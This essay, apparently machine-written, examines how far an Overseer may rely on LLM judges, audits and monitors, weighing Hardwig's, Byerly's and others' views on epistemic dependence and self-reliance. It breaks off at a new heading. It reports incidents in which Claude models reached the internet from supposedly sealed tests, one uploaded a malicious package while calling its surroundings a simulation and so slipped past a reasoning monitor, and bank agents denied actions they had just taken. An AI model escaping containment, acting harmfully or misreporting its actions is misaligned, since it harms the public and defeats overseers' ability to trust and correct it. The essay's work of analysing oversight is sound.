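# Relying on AI Assessments of AI Systems and the Value of Judging for Oneself

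## AI systems that assess other AI systems

An AI assessor is an AI system that evaluates another AI system's answers, behaviour or safety. The usual kind is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to grade outputs. LLMs are the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use LLM judges to rank models against each other, to search for dangerous behaviour before a release and to monitor systems already in use. The Overseer, the person or body responsible for deciding whether an AI system may be trained further, released or used, can now base that decision on an AI assessor's verdicts without having read the outputs at issue. When Anthropic, which develops Claude, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it called the model its "most aligned" so far (roughly, the one that best behaves as intended) based on the scores of an automated audit.

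### Why machines do the reading

AI systems are used to assess other AI systems mainly because of the volume of text to review. Language models write a growing share of all text, and people never read much of it, such as the plans and drafts that one program passes to the next. Human review has not kept pace, according to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). On July 23, 2026, for example, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts (records of what a model received, wrote and did) to find tests in which a Claude model had reached the real internet from an environment that should have had no connection. By the next day it had identified three incidents. That scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. After a fourth incident came to light in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses,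 and Claude then reviewed them. At one minute per transcript, that review would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

Cost is another reason to use AI judges. Yu's *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes human evaluation as the gold standard for qualities such as usefulness, but slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics are cheap, but they count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and on open-ended tasks their scores often correlate poorly with human judgments. An LLM judge is nearly as cheap and can follow instructions about what to look for. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) studies whether models abandon their answers under pressure. Producing its transcripts took hours of computing, while about 1,000 calls to the judge took minutes and cost next to nothing.

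Some work is also hard to check however much time the reader has, and the difficulty that makes people want an AI assessor can make the work hard for the assessor too. An AI agent, an LLM that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, leaves a long log. To tell whether a coding agent followed its instructions, a reader has to track every action and work out whether the combined result satisfies the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their bounds, found that LLM judges agreed strongly with people on narrower checks, such as those on file reading, but struggled to judge whether agents had followed their instructions.

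### One assessment, step by step

*UDHRBench* (2026) uses an AI judge to test LLM answers on human rights. The judge receives a question, a model's response to it, and instructions, which come in a minimal version, a detailed version and a version with four worked examples. It returns a structured record containing a label, "Aligned" or "Misaligned", and a rating from 1 (fully aligned) to 9 (fully misaligned). It handles each question–response pair separately and sees neither the labels that people gave nor its own earlier verdicts. A program then has to combine the records for all 3,356 pairs into an aggregate, such as the share of responses with a given label. In other set-ups, the judge picks the better of two answers or works through a checklist of narrow criteria.

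Every one of these steps involves a choice that can move the result. Take the item. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* points out that what a judge sees depends on who built the check. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents handling bank customers' requests, shows how much can hang on this. Two LLM judges read the agents' messages alongside the actions the agents had in fact executed. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule, both judges found that its message denied the very action it had just carried out. A reviewer with only the conversation would have marked those episodes as correct refusals. (The customer's follow-up was scripted and presupposed a refusal, which may have invited the denials.)

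An assessment also depends on the judges' instructions and on how missing scores are handled. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two judges, who received whole transcripts but were told to score only the parts that one participant had written, giving a whole number and brief evidence for each quality. The researchers then averaged the two judges' scores. One judge declined to rate 126 of the 893 transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the other declined 9. Where one score was missing, the researchers used the other alone, and where both were missing, they dropped the transcript. This procedure is reasonable, but the average rests on less evidence for the most dangerous subjects, and a reader who saw only the average could not tell.

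Software can also miscount an AI judge's verdicts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports a first run in which the judge had apparently marked 190 answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, for a very small model answering trivia questions. The program that collected the verdicts searched each one for the word "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it counted every incorrect verdict as correct. The researchers knew the total was impossible partly because they had read some transcripts themselves and seen the model commit to a wrong answer.

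Checking a judge's verdicts requires ground truth, meaning correct verdicts established independently of the judge. Usually people supply it. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, three annotators labelled each of 200 randomly chosen cases, and the majority decided. Researchers can also build the ground truth in. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours, so they know beforehand what a competent audit should find. But human labels can be wrong. In *The Harness Is the Model*, the author coded 100 of the 3,120 episodes without seeing the judges' labels, and later had to correct nine of those codes because the coding sheet had left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run. The first version of the judges' prompt had left out the same check, so if nobody had noticed, the author and the judges could have agreed because both were missing the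 same information.

### Grading, auditing and monitoring

In *UDHRBench*, each verdict grades one existing answer. An audit assesses more broadly how a model tends to behave, including in situations where nobody has yet observed it. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, uses three models for this. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates everything in it, from the user's messages to the software tools' responses, to draw out some behaviour from the target model. A judge model then grades the transcript for the extent to which the behaviour appeared.

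Anthropic's own audits use the same method at a larger scale. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's testing) came out in April 2026, Anthropic started from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Two investigator models each explored every scenario, producing about 2,300 sessions, and a judge scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The published figures are averages over all the sessions.

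An audit can therefore fail in a way that grading cannot, because even if the judge reads every transcript correctly, the auditor may never have created the situation in which the model would have misbehaved. Something like this happened with the internet incidents. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A clean audit is evidence about the scenarios the auditor tried, and it leaves open how far that evidence applies to others.

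A monitor assesses a system at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact, where a flag prompts someone to investigate what has already happened, from measures that block an action before it takes effect. The difference matters when the harm is hard to undo. Anthropic later ran its monitors over the transcripts of three of the incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the after-the-fact monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor's verdict followed that account.

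### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Whatever the kind of assessment, an Overseer who accepts the verdict relies on evidence they do not have. This is epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on the strength of another's work that one has not checked, and often could not check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, where evidence means whatever counts toward establishing that the thing is true.

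Hardwig imagines two people, A and B. A has looked into a claim and has good evidence for it. B has no evidence for the claim, but has good reasons to believe that A has done the necessary inquiry, and so that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig holds that this gives B good reasons to believe it too. He thinks B's belief can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and, absurdly, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. He doesn't think people can avoid this problem by thinking for themselves on every subject, because they would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational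 beliefs".

Hardwig's main example comes from particle physics and resembles the scan of the 481 million transcripts. A paper with 99 authors reported 47 events of the kind the team was looking for and based its measurement on the 37 that passed further checks. To find the 47 events, the team split into five groups, examined about 2.5 million pictures, and measured 300,000 of the more interesting events. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Hardwig says many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own paper was produced. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the community rather than to any single member.

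Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows the subject, not that the claim is true. He argues that B's learning about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and counts B's good reason for trusting A as evidence for the claim. That seems closer to ordinary usage, in which a reliable thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. But Hardwig says most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. If A did the work badly, B's trust may still be reasonable, but it rests on no good evidence.

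A layperson can check on an expert only by asking someone else who knows the field well enough to rate that expert. Hardwig grants that this is often sensible, but it extends the layperson's dependence on experts without ending it. He also allows that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Where the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to having picked a side on other grounds.

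*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardwig's idea from people to AI systems, which increasingly rely on other AI systems, and warns that critical review by people could disappear. The paper acknowledges that some philosophers deny that an AI system has justified beliefs, in which case an LLM judge has no "good reasons" for anything. It replies that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding them, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. On that reading, Hardwig's formula must change to require that the Overseer have good reasons to believe that this judge's verdicts are reliably correct on items like these. A human expert's training and years of inquiry can partly supply such reasons, but for an LLM judge the obvious source is a comparison with ground truth.

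### An Overseer with 100,000 transcripts

Suppose an Overseer has to decide whether to release a model that produced 100,000 transcripts in testing. The Overseer hasn't read any of the transcripts, but has a favourable report from an LLM judge that read them all.

One person reading all 100,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would need more than eight years of full-time work. If ten of the transcripts contain something that ought to stop the release, a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the Overseer would have to read about 26,000. The Overseer can use a sample of 200 to learn about common faults and to test the judge, but has to rely on something that has read the rest to find rare and serious faults.

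An Overseer may rely on others for some or all of three things: the verdict that the model is fit for release, the choice of assessor (including the judging model, its instructions and the material it sees), and the evidence that the assessor is reliable. An Overseer who personally labels 200 transcripts and compares the labels with the judge's has some first-hand evidence of reliability, but still relies on the judge's verdict for the other 99,800. One who rereads every transcript the judge flagged has checked those flags, but still relies on the judge for every transcript it did not flag.

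Until its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had always given the investigator's role to a variant of an earlier model, to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own outputs favourably. Mythos Preview was much better at eliciting bad behaviour, so the company ran the audit twice, once with a variant of the older Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. It reported that the two runs ranked the models in broadly the same way and showed no sign of self-favouring. Outside readers of the system card rely on Anthropic for the scores, the reasons for choosing these judges and the finding that the choice did no harm.

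The evidence of reliability tends to get the least attention of the pieces. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observe in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that researchers rarely scrutinise LLM judges beyond comparing their output with human labels. The remedy they survey is to have another LLM judge the judge, which puts a machine in the place of Hardwig's C.

A judge's report also doesn't cover material the judge never received. In its July scan, Anthropic relied on an AI-run search that missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the missing set contained the fourth incident. Like Anthropic that July, the Overseer with the favourable report has a result that may well be right but hasn't seen first-hand what it leaves out.

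Whether the Overseer should accept the report depends on when a machine's verdict on another machine deserves belief, and on whether delegating the assessment is justified when a release depends on it. Hardwig shows that accepting such a verdict can be rational, but not whether it is rational for this judge and these transcripts. A separate question is what the Overseer loses by accepting even a correct verdict from an excellent judge. On his last page, Hardwig says that this kind of dependence threatens individual autonomy and responsibility, but he leaves the subject for another occasion.

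## Self-reliance and the argument from cognitive achievement

Hardwig's case against thinking for oneself on every subject is practical, so depending on others could still be a pity. Similarly, someone who needs glasses may think it would be better to see well without them. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker takes roughly this view of depending on others for knowledge, and Linda Zagzebski rejects it. T. Ryan Byerly defends self-reliance against Zagzebski by pointing to things people can achieve only by judging for themselves.

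### Fricker's ideal and Zagzebski's case against it

Fricker describes an autonomous knower who accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker doesn't recommend this to human beings. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy, quote her view that a person who tried it would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". But she also imagines a superior being that could find out everything it wanted to know without relying on anyone else's word. Fricker says she might regret not being such a being, just as she might regret that she can't fly or live to be 300.

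An Overseer with those powers could read 481 million transcripts unaided. On Fricker's view, that Overseer would be in a better position than one who learned the same facts from an LLM judge, even if the judge never made a mistake. Byerly's more exact claim, in *The Special Value of Epistemic Self-Reliance*, is that a fully self-reliant life is better than one that isn't, provided that it doesn't sacrifice anything else of epistemic value, such as the extent of what the person knows. He mentions a test that compares two gods who know everything, one of whom found it all out alone while the other learned it all from the first. Anyone who thinks better of the god who found it out must think that self-reliance has some value besides the knowledge it brings. Byerly says Zagzebski comes close to conceding this.

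Zagzebski nevertheless rejects the ideal of self-reliance. An epistemic egoist, in her terms, is someone who trusts their own faculties more than other people's, all else being equal. In *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy* (2007), she distinguishes three degrees of egoism and argues that all three are incoherent. Her fullest case is in the book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which she summarised in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). There she says that the ideal dominates much of today's discussion but has no support in the work of Plato, Descartes, Locke or Kant.

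Zagzebski's main argument starts from self-trust. People can't check whether their memory, senses and reasoning lead to the truth without using those same faculties, so any such check is circular. She concludes that everyone has to place some basic trust in their own faculties, and that doing so is rational. She then argues from consistency, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Authority* explains. Rational people treat like cases alike, and other people's faculties are relevantly like one's own, so anyone who trusts their own faculties is committed to trusting other people's too. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) calls epistemic egoism as indefensible as ethical egoism, its counterpart in morals.

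This argument supports only a weak form of trust. Another person's belief is always a reason to believe the same thing, and a stronger reason if that person formed the belief conscientiously, but other evidence can easily outweigh that reason. The philosopher Charity Anderson objects that the principle will therefore rarely change what anyone ought to believe. Zagzebski takes no position on how often it will, but replies that trusting other people's beliefs until there is reason not to is very different from refusing to trust them until they have been shown to be trustworthy.

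The argument also applies only to sources whose faculties are relevantly like one's own. An LLM judge reads and writes as people do, but it acquired those abilities very differently and may fail in different cases. Consistency alone therefore does not seem to commit an Overseer to trusting it. The Overseer would need evidence of how well the judge performs.

Zagzebski uses "autonomy" to mean governing one's own beliefs conscientiously, which she distinguishes from self-reliance. A person who does this will sometimes judge that someone else is more likely to be right, and should then believe what that person believes. Whether that belief should replace the person's own reasons or join them is a further question. Other philosophers also include depending on others well as part of autonomy. Matheson and Lougheed report Nathan King's view that autonomy lies between two vices: servility, or handing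 over one's whole intellectual life, and isolation, or ignoring what others have worked out.

All this counts against self-reliance as a policy of distrust, but it leaves open whether a person loses something by taking another's word. Someone can trust an expert completely and still want to work out the answer themselves, and Byerly's defence starts from that possibility.

### Byerly's argument

Byerly defines epistemic self-reliance as relying on one's own faculties, rather than those of others, to form and keep beliefs. Self-reliance in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require distrust. For example, a castaway with nobody to ask is self-reliant without having refused anyone's help.

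His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some cognitive achievements require self-reliance.
2. Those achievements are valuable.
3. So self-reliance has a special instrumental value, as the only way to get them.

A cognitive achievement is a success in thinking, such as reaching a truth, that is due to the thinker's own abilities. Byerly claims only instrumental value for self-reliance because he doubts that it makes sense to practise it merely for its own sake.

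Byerly defends the premise about value in two ways. The first appeals to achievements in general. An archer who hits the bullseye through skill has done something more valuable than one who hits it by luck. Some philosophers think every achievement adds value to a life just by being an achievement, even if its aim was bad. Byerly is willing to accept this, but for readers who find it hard to accept, he offers a second defence, which treats a thing as valuable if people who are functioning normally are widely motivated to get it. Jonathan Kvanvig has argued this way for the value of understanding, and Byerly suggests that the same approach could work for achievements, perhaps excluding those with bad aims.

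Neither defence settles how much an achievement is worth. The appeal to motivation also has a weakness, because people often want things of doubtful value, such as being thought right when they are wrong. Still, it would be odd to say that working something out has no value. Most people who have done it prefer it to having been told, at least on subjects they care about.

The premise that some achievements require self-reliance follows almost directly from the definition of an achievement. If the success must come from the thinker's own abilities, someone who never relies on those abilities can't achieve it. Byerly adds that such a person may never develop the abilities.

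This result is narrower than Fricker's ideal. It shows that a person who always defers misses something of value, which is a reason to practise self-reliance sometimes, but it doesn't follow that a human life gets better the more self-reliant it is. Byerly accepts that people can probably also achieve things by relying on others. The 99 physicists in Hardwig's example did something together that none of them could have done alone, and a fully self-reliant person would have had no part in it.

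### Joe, Sally and the Sudoku puzzles

In Byerly's first example, Joe, a recent convert to Christianity, wants to know the major truths in the first chapter of Ephesians. His friend Sally has just finished a dissertation on that chapter after five years of work. She has read the best ancient manuscripts in the original Greek, studied the commentaries and presented her work to other experts. She tells Joe that the chapter communicates ten major truths and lists them, and he believes her. If she is right, Joe and Sally have the same true beliefs, and Byerly allows that both may have knowledge. But Sally has achieved more, because reaching the truth was much more her own doing.

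Sally isn't fully self-reliant, since she learned from commentators and from other scholars' comments. So the example compares a person who relies on others a little with one who relies on them for nearly everything. Sally also has better evidence than Joe, and she presumably understands the chapter, which is good in itself. A sceptic could say that these two differences explain why she seems to have done better, and that achievement adds nothing.

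The Sudoku examples separate these things more clearly. Edward and his wife Jen are both keen on the puzzles. In the first version, Edward moves up a level and finds the new puzzle hard. Jen can see the answer and offers to tell him. He declines because he wants to work it out himself, and after a few minutes of hard thinking he does. If he had let Jen tell him each number, he would have had the same correct grid, but it would be strange to say that he had solved the puzzle. Better evidence can't explain the difference, because Edward could check a grid that Jen had dictated against the rules and be as certain as anyone that it was right, without having solved it.

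In the second version, Edward is comfortable with beginners' puzzles and tries an intermediate one. He is competent at this level too, but Jen is faster and makes fewer mistakes. In the third, Edward has never done a Sudoku and is unreliable at them. Byerly uses these versions to answer two objections about cases where the self-reliant person is likely to be wrong.

### When the self-reliant person is less reliable

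Suppose Edward is more likely to get the right numbers by asking Jen than by working them out himself. Byerly develops an objection from Zagzebski's book about cases like this. If asking is the better way to reach the truth, a person who insists on working alone doesn't seem to deserve extra credit for reaching it. Working alone wouldn't even be sensible from a purely cognitive point of view.

Byerly replies that even if Edward earns no extra credit for reaching the truth, he still solves the puzzle, which he couldn't have done by asking Jen. Byerly is also tempted by a bolder reply, that solving a puzzle may just be filling it in correctly in a way that earns a certain level of credit. Edward would then get more credit for reaching the truth, even though he took the less reliable route.

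The more modest reply is enough for the argument and is convincing for Sudoku. Byerly concludes that "getting to the truth is not all that matters to us" when we think, since how we get there also matters. But he doesn't say that self-reliance is always worth it. Turning down a more reliable source raises the chance of being wrong, which he calls an epistemic risk, and sometimes that risk is too high.

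The other objection concerns someone who is unreliable, whether or not anyone better is available. If such a person happens to reach the truth alone, that hardly looks like an achievement. Byerly answers that an achievement has to come from a genuine ability, so someone who reaches the truth without one doesn't have the kind of success he is defending. His argument therefore doesn't apply to this case, and the case is not a counterexample to it.

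That reply depends on what counts as an ability, which Byerly deliberately leaves open. Some philosophers hold that a cognitive ability must reliably lead to the truth. Others think that a careful and open-minded person has the relevant virtue even if she doesn't often reach the truth. An Overseer might read every transcript closely but miss most cases of subtle deception. When she does catch one, philosophers who require reliability would deny that she has exercised an ability, while the others might call it an achievement. The stricter standard seems right for someone whose job is to catch deception.

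Byerly still thinks an unreliable beginner can have good reason to try. Edward achieves nothing when he attempts his first Sudoku, but trying is how he will acquire the skill to achieve something later. This extends the value of self-reliance to people who aren't good at a task, as long as practice will make them better. Sudoku is well suited to practice because a wrong number sooner or later produces a clash in the grid. But a person who misjudges a transcript may never find out, and could read hundreds without improving.

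### Credit, knowledge and Lackey's objection

Byerly takes his account of achievement from credit theories of knowledge, which John Greco, Ernest Sosa and Wayne Riggs have defended. On these theories, a person who knows something deserves credit for believing the truth, and this is what makes knowledge better than a lucky guess. If that were right, someone who took a belief from an AI assessor and deserved no credit for it wouldn't have knowledge.

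Jennifer Lackey argues that credit theories are false. In her example, a visitor arrives in Chicago and asks a stranger the way to the Sears Tower, and the stranger, who knows the city well, gives perfect directions. Lackey says the visitor now knows where the tower is, but the belief is true almost entirely because of the stranger's ability, not the visitor's. Credit theorists could lower the standard so that asking a sensible-looking adult is enough, but then they would also have to give credit in cases of luck that their theory was supposed to exclude. Lackey's example is a driver who sees the one real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The driver's good eyesight explains her true belief far better than the visitor's choice of stranger explains his, yet credit theorists deny that she knows she has seen a barn.

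Greco answers that people can share credit, so the visitor can deserve some even though the stranger did most of the work. Riggs, in *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), argues that the problem has little to do with the knowledge coming from another person. Vaesen, in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4* (2011), says that objections like Lackey's work only for people who accept certain controversial background assumptions.

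Byerly's argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because he never assumes that knowledge is an achievement. Lackey's example even helps him. If the visitor has knowledge and the credit belongs to the stranger, then a person can know something without having achieved much, as Byerly suggests Joe does. The example also limits what his argument can show. An Overseer who takes an assessor's word may still know that a model is fit for release, but lacks the achievement of having found that out.

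### Ahlstrom-Vij on cognitive outsourcing

Some philosophers would reply that nothing of epistemic importance is missing. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) tests this claim with an extreme case. Ted learns a great deal from online sources but knows nothing about their credentials. He collects no further information and believes whatever they tell him, so he would accept a falsehood as readily as a truth. Ahlstrom-Vij calls this cognitive outsourcing and asks whether there is an epistemic problem with it "as such".

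Ahlstrom-Vij defines both parts of the question. An epistemic problem is anything that makes it harder for a person to form true beliefs and avoid false ones. A problem is with something as such if people can't solve it without changing that thing. If a computer won't start because its hard drive has crashed, the owner has to replace the drive, so the problem is with the drive as such. If a cook sometimes burns the food, turning down the heat would help, but so would more oil or more stirring, so the problem isn't with the heat as such. Ahlstrom-Vij then goes through five possible problems with Ted's outsourcing.

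*Unreliability.* If Ted's sources are often wrong, he will be too. This is an epistemic problem, but Ted could keep outsourcing if somebody improved the sources. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that societies do this all the time, for instance by training teachers and controlling what evidence a jury hears. Improving Ted's ability to judge sources could well be harder, because people are barely better than chance at telling when someone is lying and can't easily judge competence in a field they don't know.

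*Gullibility.* Ted's sources might be reliable only by luck, so that he could easily have ended up with bad ones. He might also ignore any defeater, meaning evidence that a belief is false or that its source can't be relied on in this case. Ahlstrom-Vij agrees that these could be epistemic problems, but he thinks reliable sources solve them too, if they would stay reliable in any situation that could easily have come about. For example, a good school makes sure that its substitute teachers are competent. Ted might still hold a belief in remote circumstances where it was false, but nobody can guard against every such possibility, whether they outsource or not.

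Lackey holds that trusting a source without any positive reason to think it reliable is irrational. Ahlstrom-Vij can't find a sense of "irrational" that makes this claim both true and important. Ted, who trusts reliable sources without looking into them, doesn't contradict himself, and if people don't choose their beliefs, he can't be blamed for his. He could have chosen to investigate his sources, but if he had done it well, he would have learned that they were reliable and carried on as before. A bad investigation might have led him to abandon them for worse ones. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that trusting sources in this way isn't an epistemic problem.

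*Dependency.* Ted relies on other people to do the inquiring, so not everyone can be like him. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts this but finds no epistemic problem here either. Laypeople depend on scientists in the same way, and he sees nothing unhealthy in that. If the scientists were misleading them, the problem would be unreliability rather than dependence.

*Lack of autonomy.* Ted is far from Fricker's autonomous knower. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that even Locke and Kant held up such a person as an ideal, and he argues that even if this were an ideal, people might have no reason to pursue it. An ideal political state may not be worth pursuing if reaching it requires a bloody revolution, and people who tried to do without others' knowledge would likewise miss a great deal of truth. If autonomy instead means depending on others appropriately, Ted may already have it. Either way, Ahlstrom-Vij again finds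 no epistemic problem.

Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't claim to have proved that outsourcing is harmless, since there may be problems he hasn't considered. One possible problem missing from his list is the loss of achievement, which Byerly raises. It couldn't count as an epistemic problem by Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, because Ted's beliefs are no less true for being somebody else's work. Ahlstrom-Vij holds that only true belief and the avoidance of error matter in thinking, while Byerly's examples seem to show that people reasonably care about something more.

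An instrumentalist like Ahlstrom-Vij could answer that Edward turns down Jen's help because solving puzzles is fun. His choice would then be a sensible way to spend an evening, with no bearing on what is good in belief. This is a fair reply about Sudoku but a less convincing one about Sally, whose five years of work would still seem to have given her something Joe lacks even if she hadn't enjoyed any of it. But much of what she gained may be understanding, so her case doesn't settle the matter either.

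### Three Overseers

Byerly doesn't discuss AI, but I apply his argument to Overseers here. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 transcripts in testing, which one person could read in about four weeks at ten minutes each. Three Overseers decide separately whether the model is fit for release. Ruth reads all the transcripts. Omar accepts an LLM judge's score. Ines labels 200 randomly chosen transcripts before looking at the judge's verdicts, finds that the verdicts match her labels on 190 of them, and accepts the verdicts on the other 800. All three correctly conclude that the model is fit for release.

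Ruth is in Sally's position. If she reads transcripts well, her success is due to her own ability and is an achievement on Byerly's account. But it isn't purely hers, because somebody else, possibly an auditor model, chose the situations in which the model was tested, and she relies on software to have recorded what happened. Unlike Edward, who has the whole puzzle in front of him, Ruth sees only the part of the model's behaviour that the test brought out.

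Omar is in Joe's position, or in Ted's if he knows nothing about the judge's record. His conclusion is true, and he may know that it is if he has good reasons to trust the judge, but he deserves little credit for it. When Joe takes Sally's word, somebody has still worked out what the chapter says, whereas the judge's conclusion may be nobody's achievement. That depends on whether an LLM judge has cognitive abilities of the kind that earn credit, which is at least as doubtful as whether it has justified beliefs. The people who built the judge deserve some credit for how well it works, but they haven't assessed this model.

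Ines has done more than Omar, because she reached 200 verdicts herself and also worked out something about the judge. Lackey allows that a patient who carefully researches a doctor's record may deserve some credit for the true beliefs the doctor then supplies, and Ines seems to deserve credit for the other 800 verdicts in the same way. She also meets a standard that Matheson and Lougheed quote from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, that an autonomous person may rely on other people's judgement but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. Omar has no such reasons if he has seen only the score.

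Ines's achievement is easy to overstate, though. If her labels are right, agreement on 190 out of 200 transcripts suggests that the judge is correct on between 91% and 97% of transcripts like these. That is good evidence about its routine verdicts, but she has very little evidence about whether it catches the serious violations that ought to stop a release. If one transcript in 100 contained such a violation, her sample would include about two, and a judge that caught only half of all serious violations would still have a one in four chance of catching both. To learn more, she would have to label a set of transcripts chosen because they contain serious violations.

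Her check also depends on her own skill. Either she or the judge could be wrong on the ten transcripts where they disagree, and her labels can count as ground truth only if she reads transcripts well. So she needs the same ability as Ruth, although she uses it on fewer cases.

This also matters for Ahlstrom-Vij's argument that Ted can go on outsourcing as long as somebody makes sure his sources are good. For AI assessors, that somebody is often the Overseer, whose job is more like choosing a school's textbooks than reading them as a pupil. Ahlstrom-Vij's claim that Ted would gain nothing by checking works only because the example stipulates that his sources are reliable. An Overseer doesn't know beforehand whether the judge is reliable, and if it turns out to be bad, checking saves her from a mistake. An instrumentalist can therefore agree that Ines did better than Omar without giving any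 weight to achievement.

### Errors that other people pay for

The achievement itself is hardest to defend when the judge is better than the person. If Edward turns down Jen's help and gets the puzzle wrong, he has only spoiled a grid, whereas if Ruth ignores a more accurate judge and releases a dangerous model, her mistake harms the people who use it and others who may never have heard of it. Byerly says that an epistemic risk is only sometimes worth taking, but in all of his Sudoku cases the person who takes the risk is also the one who would suffer if it went badly.

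A rough calculation shows how much this changes. Let *r* be the chance that Ruth makes the wrong decision if she relies on her own reading, and *j* the chance that she makes it if she relies on the judge. Let *H* be the harm done by a wrong decision and *A* the value of her achievement. She gets the achievement only if she succeeds, so its expected value is (1 − *r*) × *A*. The expected extra harm is (*r* − *j*) × *H*. If the two are simply weighed against each other, Ruth should rely on her own reading only when

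(1 − *r*) × *A* > (*r* − *j*) × *H*.

Suppose Ruth would be wrong 10% of the time and the judge 4%. Then 0.9 × *A* has to be greater than 0.06 × *H*, so her achievement has to be worth more than a fifteenth of the harm. A Sudoku easily meets this condition because a mistake does almost no harm. For a model that might help someone attack a hospital's computers, it is very hard to believe that one person's satisfaction in having judged well, or the value it adds to her life, is close to a fifteenth of the harm.

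Even this calculation may be too generous to Ruth, because it lets a benefit to her make up for harm to other people. They haven't agreed to run a higher risk so that she can achieve something, and on many moral views she has no right to impose it on them for that reason. A surgeon who turned down a safer technique because the harder one was a greater achievement would be acting wrongly, however skilled. Byerly's argument is also about what makes a person's life better, and an Overseer may be a company's board or a government agency, which has no life to improve in this sense, though its staff do.

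The conflict disappears if Ruth is more accurate than the judge, since her own reading then gives her both the achievement and the better decision. It is smaller when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. But when a judge is known to be more accurate and the stakes are high, the value of achievement isn't a good enough reason for an Overseer to rely on her own verdict.

Byerly's example of a beginner gives an Overseer a better reason to practise judging. Edward's first attempts are worthwhile because they lead to skill, and an Overseer's skill also benefits other people. Somebody has to be able to label cases as Ines does, and to notice when a judge's verdict makes no sense. Experiments would have to show how quickly people lose such skills when they stop using them, but nobody has to practise them on a live decision. An Overseer can judge old transcripts whose correct verdicts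 other people have already established, then compare her verdicts with theirs. She gets the feedback that Edward gets from his grid, and her mistakes don't lead to a model being released.

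## Understanding and independent judgement

An Overseer who accepts a correct verdict from an LLM judge learns whether a model passed or failed, but not why. If she only repeats the verdict, she gives nobody else a further reason to believe it. Philosophers who defend thinking for oneself often appeal to understanding, which benefits the thinker, or to independent opinions, which benefit other people. Either could matter more to an Overseer's work than the achievements Byerly describes.

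### Matheson's puzzle

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, starts from two conflicting ideas. The first is that anyone who wants the truth should take the most reliable route to it, which for nearly any question is to ask somebody better placed to find the answer. The second is that something seems wrong with a life in which a person leaves nearly every question to others, even if the motive is love of truth rather than laziness.

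Matheson asks only about a novice who could easily find out what the experts think. He sets aside cases where people have to think for themselves because they have no time to consult an expert, no expert exists, or they can't tell who the experts are. In one of his examples, Luna learns the chemical formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. She could try to work it out from measurements, but she would be more likely to bungle them than to get the right answer. He compares her to an amateur baker who wants a perfect dessert when Martha Stewart, the American cookery writer, is there and willing to make it. The amateur's own attempt would add almost nothing to the chance of success and might get in Stewart's way.

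An Overseer whose LLM judge reads transcripts more accurately than she does is in much the same position as Luna.

Matheson's solution depends on the difference between deference and mere deference. Luna defers if she believes her chemist friend, and merely defers if she also makes no attempt to work through the reasons herself. Matheson argues only against mere deference, so Luna can believe her friend first and look into the chemistry afterwards, or try the problem and then check her answer with her friend. Either way, she ends up with the expert's answer, and the only downside of thinking for herself is the time and effort it takes.

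### Knowing that a model failed and understanding why

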